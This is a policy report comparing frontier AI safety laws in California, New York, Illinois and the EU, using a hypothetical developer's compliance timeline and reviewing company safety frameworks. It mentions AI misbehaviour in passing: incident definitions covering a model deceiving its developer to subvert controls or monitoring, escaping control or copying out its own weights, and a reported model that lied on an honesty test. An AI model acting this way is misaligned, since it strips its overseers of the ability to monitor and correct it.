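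These numbers don't show that developers are ignoring the Act. The duties for general-purpose models apply to only some of the projects on the site, and free open-source models have a partial exemption. Companies may also keep their legal work elsewhere. The researchers examined only the descriptions of changes to each project, so a developer who improved a model without mentioning the Act would not appear in the results.

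The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, retired them partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements and partly to tidy up their product range. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. As with New York's employers, outsiders can most easily see a change when a company withdraws a product.

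Smaller developers often use free online checkers to find out what the Act requires. Tao and colleagues examined 12 of these and tested eight on six imaginary AI systems, including a recruitment tool and a spam filter. The checkers covered the Act's risk categories fairly consistently but often left out duties on data quality and cybersecurity. Their advice tended to repeat the law without specifying who should do what, so a developer could easily end up with an official-looking report and still not know what to fix.

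Other users don't provide much of a check either. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that accused a project of breaking the Act. One person started ten of them, and others reported that person for spam in three.

### Clear duties and the power to stop a service

| Case | How clear is the duty? | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Can the authority stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
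| New York hiring audits | Unclear, because employers judge whether it applies | Rarely | It relies mainly on fines |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Clear on notices and age checks, disputed on training data | Yes, for anything visible to users | Yes, and the Garante did so |
| EU intimate-image ban | Clear for undressing apps, less so for general tools | Yes for public apps, rarely for private use | Yes in law, but untested |
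| AI Act duties on Hugging Face | Unclear to some developers | They can see missing documents but can't verify most claims | Yes, for general-purpose models |

The power to stop a service explains much of the difference between Italy and New York. The Garante didn't have to wait for a complaint or prove that ChatGPT had injured anyone, and OpenAI lost users with every day of delay. A New York employer could publish no audit, say that the law didn't cover it, and not expect an inspection.

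But this power works best when the regulator knows what to ask for. OpenAI could add a form or an age question in a few weeks because engineers already knew how to build them, but it said it had no way to correct false statements about people, so the Garante could not get those fixed as quickly. A regulator that stops a frontier model over weak safeguards would face the same problem and have to choose between keeping a popular service offline indefinitely and accepting a partial fix.

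New York's problem would be easier to solve. The city could define covered tools by what the software does, so that employers no longer decide which tools are covered, and require every employer to file its audit with the city. Gerchick and her colleagues recommend a public register of this kind. Inspectors could then start with employers that use the software but haven't filed an audit.

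## What the frontier AI laws require of a developer

Three American states and the EU have frontier AI laws. These laws use fixed thresholds for computing power and, in the United States, for revenue, so developers have less room to decide for themselves whether they are covered than employers under New York City's hiring law, who can often do so. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties since 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect in January 2027, although Illinois' main duties start a year later.

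### Which companies have to comply

Suppose Larkfield had revenue of $600 million in 2026. On 1 February 2027 it sets a budget of 2 × 10^26 computing operations for a new model and starts training. It plans to use the model internally first, then release it in California and the EU.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a training threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of that size, so Larkfield has duties before it has a finished model. Larkfield is also a "large" frontier developer because its revenue in the previous calendar year was over $500 million.

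If Larkfield's revenue were $450 million, it would have far fewer duties. It would have to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the rules that protect staff, but it would not need a safety framework. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law but couldn't be fined under it.

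The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. The Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it, according to the comparison of these laws by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold.

Article 55 of the AI Act then requires the company to evaluate its model, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks (the Act's term for severe, large-scale ones), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it, as Larkfield decides to do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and Meta has declined. A company that doesn't sign must prove in some other way that it complies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen,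 2026) quotes the Commission's warning that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to test their models.

Any compute threshold can miss a small but capable model, as SB 1047 would have missed o1-mini. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. Legislators would still have to change the law to adopt them.

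### Which risks count

SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
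- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. It excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, and anything the federal government does lawfully.

The definition's wording on human oversight seems to exclude a billion-dollar hack in which a criminal directs the model through each step, because the model then has a human supervisor. The EU's Code of Practice covers cyber offence whether or not a human supervises the model. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

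### A safety framework with legal force

A large frontier developer in California must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of the weights, and the internal governance that ensures staff follow the framework. Larkfield has no grace period under SB 53, so its framework must be ready when training starts.

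The company decides what to commit to in its framework. Larkfield must explain how it sets its threshold for biological weapons, for instance, but SB 53 doesn't specify one. Larkfield must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

This leaves a gap if the new model fails a test and the framework requires Larkfield to hold it back. Larkfield could apparently rewrite that part of the framework without anyone's permission, release the model and publish the change up to 30 days later. It would have to justify the change publicly, and it could not make misleading statements about its compliance in the meantime.

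Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether New York requires more than California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical, while METR says New York's must be more detailed. The disagreement comes from the wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It lists the same ten topics as California's law, but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A court or regulator could treat this difference as significant or ignore it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's law also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

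In Europe, Larkfield must adopt a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give the AI Office a copy. It must explain how Larkfield decides whether a risk is acceptable and who is responsible for each part of the work. Unlike the state laws, the Code sets a minimum standard for security. A company must aim to protect its weights at least against outside attackers who don't work for a government and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out.

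### Internal use and release

On 1 June 2027 Larkfield's engineers start using the finished model to write the company's own software. Under SB 53 this isn't deployment, because nobody outside the company has access, so Larkfield doesn't have to publish a report yet. But it must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

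By default, a company sends OES a summary every three months, but it can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs OES in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state has to agree to the schedule. The public can't see the summaries, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has looked for danger or only offered reassurance. The summaries matter because a company may use a model internally for months with weaker safeguards than its customers would get.

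Larkfield releases the model on 1 September. By then it must publish a transparency report, which many developers will include in the system card they already issue with a new model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts in the report, such as the release date, intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

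Larkfield may lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators, provided that its framework doesn't promise to use them. It may also report a bad test result and still release the model, as long as its framework allows this. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years.

Before the European release, Larkfield must also send the AI Office a longer report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The Code calls for independent outsiders to evaluate each new model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before launch, about four times as long as Larkfield's testing team used to get.

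### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these four events:

1. Unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration (removal), that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
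4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York and Illinois copied this definition, which leaves out many events that most people would call serious. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network and does $10 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer has to report this only if the agent also deceived the developer in the way item 4 describes. The theft of a model's weights doesn't qualify either until somebody gets hurt, even though the best time to warn people is when the theft happens.

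Larkfield encounters this gap on 10 October, when its security staff discover that an intruder has copied the weights. The Code of Practice gives Larkfield five days to tell the AI Office, but California requires no report.

On 20 October Larkfield learns that someone used the stolen copy to attack a hospital in France, and that a patient died as a result. The death makes the theft a critical safety incident, which California allows 15 days to report. The Code allows ten days after a death, but only two if the attack also seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, which may well include a hospital. If more people are in imminent danger, Larkfield must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours under SB 53.

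| Event in 2027 | What Larkfield owes | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts, 1 February | Safety framework | The public, on its website | Already due |
| | Notice that the model will pass the EU threshold | European Commission | 15 February |
| | Safety and security framework | AI Office | Adopted within four weeks of the notice |
| Internal use starts, 1 June | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | OES | Every three months, unless Larkfield sets another schedule |
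| Release, 1 September | Transparency report | The public, on its website | On or before 1 September |
| | Safety and security model report | AI Office | Before the EU release |
| Theft discovered, 10 October | Serious incident report | AI Office | 15 October |
| Death discovered, 20 October | Critical safety incident report | OES | 4 November |
| | Serious incident report | AI Office | 30 October, or 22 October for critical infrastructure |
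| | Warning, if more people are in imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority | 21 October |
| While the incident continues | Progress reports | AI Office | At least every four weeks |
| Incident resolved | Final report, with the root cause | AI Office | Within 60 days |

If Larkfield also offered the model in New York or Illinois, it would have 72 hours to report the death to that state. The 72 hours start when staff know enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which can be before the company is certain. In California, the reporting period starts when the company "discovers" the incident, and SB 53 doesn't specify how sure the company has to be.

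Larkfield would also need to file a disclosure statement in both states, naming its main owners and a contact person, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

### Staff who report a danger

Employees often know about a broken promise long before a regulator does. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot punish them for reporting that the company has broken the law, or for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

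SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Directors must see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This high standard of proof makes the protection stronger than the rest of the law might suggest.

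The main weakness of SB 53's special whistleblower protection is that it covers few people. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify, because assessing risk isn't part of their job. That engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a violation of the law. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can do something very dangerous without violating it, and an engineer who reports that danger has less protection than a colleague on the risk team. The special protection also applies only to employees and doesn't cover reports to journalists.

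The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but New York's general employment law already protects staff who report a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than California by amending the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify whom the employee must tell, so METR thinks it may protect someone who goes to the press. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected staff who report breaches of the AI Act, if EU law governs their contracts.

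### Penalties and a comparison

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A company is liable if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its risks, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so releasing a model in breach of the framework could count as one violation or several. New York's limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same amounts as New York and added a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement.

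The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, that is at least $18 million.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
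| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, with exceptions both ways |
| Revenue test for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | Sent to the AI Office; public summary if needed |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release, partly machine-readable | Sent to the AI Office before release |
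| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside check | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent evaluation of most new models |
| Special staff protection | Risk staff | None in the act | Risk staff, and anyone who reports a violation | EU whistleblower directive |
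| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| Power to restrict a model | None | None | None | Yes |

Illinois is the first state to require audits for frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each year, an auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, but doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe.

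### Who decides what is safe enough

The state laws enforce a company's own promises, while the EU requires the company to reduce the risk and gives an official the power to disagree with the company's judgement.

California adopted SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. New York also narrowed its law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that ban out of the final law.

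There is a good case for the lighter design. Nobody yet knows which test results make a model safe enough, and a bad standard could last for years. Developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but they could ignore them without legal consequences until SB 53 made them enforceable. Prosecutors also don't need to be experts in biosecurity to determine whether a company did what it said it would do. Because the documents are public, researchers and journalists can compare them.

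The law punishes a company for breaking a promise but doesn't require it to make one. Suppose Larkfield's framework says it will hold back any model that fails a named test, while a competitor's says it will consider appropriate measures. If both companies release models that fail the test, only Larkfield has clearly broken the law. A sensible lawyer would advise Larkfield to copy the competitor's wording, or Magic's "may implement", at the next yearly review. Public criticism may discourage this, and New York's "in detail" wording may help, but neither prohibits vague promises.

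The California Legislature seems to have known that disclosure would not be enough. Its findings state that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law does not require developers to take such care.

Vague wording in a company's framework is less useful under the AI Act because the company must mitigate systemic risks whatever the framework contains. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. A company that sets itself an easy test may have to explain that choice to officials who have seen the results.

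But the EU has no fixed level of acceptable risk either. A company that signs the Code still proposes its own criteria and argues that it has met them. Whether this is stricter than California's approach depends on how well the AI Office can judge the company's argument and how willing it is to reject it. Offshore regulators in Britain and the United States could both refuse a plan, but they used that power very differently.

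Developers reasonably complain about uncertainty. Larkfield could follow its framework perfectly and still learn after launch that the Commission finds the remaining risk unacceptable. It may therefore release models later in Europe or not at all, as Meta did with one of its models. Europeans would then lose the model's benefits and avoid its risks, at least those from the official version.

The EU law also makes less information public. Companies send their most informative reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The public would probably learn more about Larkfield's model from the Californian report, although the AI Office would know much more than OES. The two laws therefore work fairly well together, and a company that sells in both places has to satisfy both.

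### Has federal law displaced the state duties?

As of December 2026, neither Congress nor the president appears to have overridden any duty in the three state frontier laws. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure against state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Congress kept similar language out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only a week later. Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

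An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. This one instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that keep them. The order makes lawsuits more likely, and a judge could still strike down a state duty, but Larkfield has to comply until that happens.

Congress could displace the state laws much more directly, since valid federal law overrides state law. The Great American AI Act, a bill Congress has not passed, would do so on a large scale. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state laws.

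The states have prepared for a federal law in different ways. In California and New York, the agency that receives incident reports can let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would let a company comply with a federal law instead of its entire state law, but only if the federal rules also required independent audits. These clauses apply when federal rules are at least as strict as the states' own. They would not preserve the state duties if Congress cancelled them and adopted weaker rules or none.

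## What frontier developers changed, and how much the law explains

In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, safety staff at AI companies often asked for more resources by arguing that the company would need their work to operate in regulated markets. Laws that had not yet taken effect also helped them make this case. The argument worked best at companies whose managers already listened to a legal or compliance department.

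It won them budgets, specialist jobs and internal policies. There is much less evidence that it won them the power to stop a launch. A few companies set up review boards, but these often lacked clear authority or a place in the development process. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that companies prioritized building and releasing products over this work.

Some of the studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies there made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues suspect that the same kind of symbolic compliance is already emerging more widely in AI work.

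How far this applies to frontier developers is uncertain, because few of the studies covered them. Most concern older predictive systems, and the evidence comes mainly from interviews. The search for studies ended in August 2025, the month the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, so none could show how a developer behaves under SB 53. Staff who have just used an upcoming law to win a budget may also overstate the law's influence. The main public evidence on frontier developers is what they have published and when.

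### What developers had promised before the laws

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published a framework by December of that year, so at least eight of the 20 had not.

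All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for released models, and 11 cover the security of the weights. Nine define abilities that would make a model dangerous. Nine also give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe much the same things, because legislators built on what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". A company's framework may therefore match the law because legislators drew on that framework.

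Companies were under some regulatory pressure when they published the early frameworks, though. Governments organised the Seoul summit, and EU member states gave the AI Act their final approval on the day the summit opened. California's legislature was considering SB 1047 at the time. Some companies may have published a framework partly to show that they didn't need a law, which would be an anticipation effect. But they can't have been responding to SB 53, which didn't exist yet.

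### New documents around the deadlines

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could enforce the EU duties from August 2026. Most of the dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit, campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Developer | Latest framework before SB 53 passed | What it published later | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter |
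|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, begun in 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025; rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | An earlier Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Signed |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Declined |
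| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No newer version in the index | Signed |

Anthropic's compliance framework shows the clearest influence of the law. Its definition of severe risk uses SB 53's figures for deaths and damage. The framework also uses the EU's term "serious incidents" and California's term "critical safety incidents".

OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. The company designed it to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California already required every large developer to publish a framework, although Mondaq calls OpenAI's document voluntary.

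The law's influence on Google and Meta is harder to judge. The index praises Google for adding manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and internal use to its framework. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that version 3.0 covered manipulation and misalignment before SB 53 took effect. The law is a more plausible explanation for the coverage of internal use, because SB 53 requires large developers to address it.

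Meta's old framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The new one adds loss of control, which is part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Meta may have added it to follow the law, but it may equally have done so to match its peers, since xAI and the Korean company Naver already covered loss of control.

According to the index, five developers published and updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Its dates only partly support this, since the versions it lists for OpenAI and xAI are older than SB 53. The xAI framework came out less than three weeks after the EU's duties began, but it was six months late under the company's Seoul promise, so either the EU's duties or the overdue promise could explain the timing.

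Developers were also publishing test results before any frontier law required it. OpenAI reported how its o1-preview model performed in tests on biological threats, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SB 53 has since made such reports compulsory.

Some improvements may also be missing from the public record. The Code of Practice calls for developers to give the AI Office a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. OpenAI and Google have signed the Code but don't publish the system prompts of their deployed models. They may now document these instructions more carefully for the AI Office without the public knowing.

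### How good are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the risk management group SaferAI, took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they quoted the relevant text, scored it and explained how the company could improve.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, so a developer with the median score could triple it by adopting what other companies already do.

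The field's youth helps explain some low scores, but it is a poor excuse for weak governance. Some criteria require things nobody yet knows how to do well. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, for example, and it is hard to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Any large company, however, can appoint an executive to oversee risk, and the median score for doing so was still zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

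The study measures what companies commit to in their frameworks, not whether they keep those commitments or how good the promised measures are. For judging the law, it is mainly useful as a baseline, since it covers versions published before SB 53 took effect. Scoring the newer versions on the same 65 criteria would show whether the text has improved.

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblower policies and past incidents. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4 is an A.

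| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C or C+ (the index gives both) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The first four companies and xAI all appear large enough to fall under SB 53's full requirements, but their framework grades range from B- to D. The law is the same for all of them, so it can't explain the differences. Anthropic was also ahead in the earlier study, before the law applied.

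Mistral, the leading European developer, came last even though the EU has the strictest frontier law. Mistral has not published a framework, despite having made the Seoul promise. This is weak evidence against the AI Act, because a framework under the Act goes to the AI Office and may never become public, Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and the Commission's enforcement powers began two months after evidence collection ended. It is stronger evidence that a promise at a summit can achieve little.

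A change in rank can also mislead. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions. In that time, the institute added indicators on military use and major incidents, and Grok edited photographs to undress the people in them. xAI also didn't answer the institute's survey this time, and answering it is one of the indicators. The three-place fall therefore doesn't measure how much xAI's safety practice changed, though none of this makes its record good.

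The index contains some evidence of what companies do, mostly from their own answers. Almost none of the companies get a fully independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after the company had used it widely internally. This matters because California learns about the risks of internal use mainly from summaries the developers write.

### Three releases that tested the promises

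A framework matters most when it conflicts with a launch. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases in which critics said a company had broken its own rules when it released a model. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such cases, so readers get the companies' replies through a critic.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as the first to reach its "High" level of cybersecurity ability. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is activating the associated safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that they may not appear to meet the framework's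 standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work on long tasks without help. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

On OpenAI's reading, the safeguard may never apply, because it depends on testing for long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to do. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this gap in its own report. But no independent party could settle the dispute before the launch. If California's attorney general sued, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI had meant by its own wording.

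The dispute over Google began the same month. On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but it published none for this update.

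A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

Solving puzzles isn't dangerous in itself, and a model can do better at them with more time to think. Google may well have done the tests. If so, it did the work without publishing the document, which is the opposite of symbolic compliance. The document still matters legally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new or "substantially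 modified" model. Whether Google was a week late depends on whether the model inside Deep Think met that description, which only Google knows.

xAI's case is simpler because its framework contained a number. In August 2025 the company said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a bigger risk with coding models, which often act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

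SB 53 had not yet passed when xAI released the model, so the company risked only embarrassment. The same release today could break the law if the limit applied to the model. That gives companies a reason to avoid numerical limits, since anyone can compare 71.9 with 50, while people still disagree about what OpenAI's framework means.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the strongest promise any frontier developer had made, which was to put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous ability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute says Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

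Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky describes the same problem as Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a company that must act on bad news has a reason not to find any. The new policy puts more weight on reporting, and requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some outside review. This is more than SB 53 requires. Someone could reasonably prefer an honest report to a pledge that tempts staff to overlook risks. But a report doesn't stop anything, and the policy leaves Anthropic free to continue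 if it finds a serious danger while a competitor is close behind.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The index reviewer who described Anthropic's new promise also judged that the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also weakened their pledges.

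Competition probably explains the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI better than SB 53 does, even though Anthropic's came just after the law made it possible to fine a developer for breaking its framework. Anthropic had already written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California, so its pause pledge carried little legal risk. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed.

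The law helps explain why Anthropic has two documents. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On that account, Anthropic put its detailed promises in the document it could not be fined for breaking, and gave California the vaguer one. Anthropic says the documents cover different risks, which could also be true. It says the scaling policy deals with threats such as human extinction or the collapse of global systems, and the compliance framework deals with the lower thresholds in the law.

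Gallagher thinks the pledge failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. A law that made every developer pause at the same point would remove that problem, at least among the companies it could cover. SB 53 instead holds each large developer only to its own promises.

### How much the law explains

Three questions help separate the law's effect from that of other causes: whether the change came before the law, whether the law required it, and whether companies outside the law's reach made the same change.

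The last question is the hardest to answer, because few companies make good comparisons. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the state, wherever the company is based. The best comparisons are companies that probably fall below the thresholds for the full duties, such as Magic and Cohere. But they are smaller and face less public attention, so they might have behaved differently even without the laws.

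| Change | Before the law? | Required by law? | Done by companies outside its reach? | How much the law explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safety frameworks, from 2023 | Yes, by up to two years | Not at the time | Yes, including Magic and Cohere | Little |
| Published test results for new models | Yes | Not at the time | Some, though often with less detail | Little so far |
| Signatures on the Code of Practice | No, but a year before enforcement | No, although the duties behind it are compulsory | They had little reason to sign | Nearly all |
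| Anthropic's compliance framework, December 2025 | Just before SB 53 took effect | Yes, but not as a separate document | No known case | Nearly all |
| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | After California's law, before New York's and Illinois' took effect | California required a framework, but not a second one | No known case | Most |
| Google's and Meta's rewrites, April 2026 | After SB 53, before EU enforcement | In part | Naver already covered loss of control | Some |
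| Weaker pledges to pause | OpenAI's yes, Anthropic's no | No, but the law allows it | Unclear | Little |

The laws best explain the documents that companies wrote specifically to comply with them. They explain less of what the developers' frameworks contain, and the public evidence doesn't link the laws to any developer's decision to delay or change a model.

The table may understate the laws' effect because it doesn't show changes they prevented. When companies are weakening their promises, a mandate can help by limiting how far they go. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it can no longer delete it and must publicly justify any material change. Before SB 53, the SaferAI researchers found that companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Without the law, some frameworks might have disappeared by now.

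The effect could also grow. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. If California requires more detail, or New York's "in detail" wording has force in practice, companies would have to rewrite the vague passages that scored badly. A good early test would be whether OpenAI clarifies when its misalignment safeguards apply, and whether the clearer version is stricter or looser than its critics' reading.

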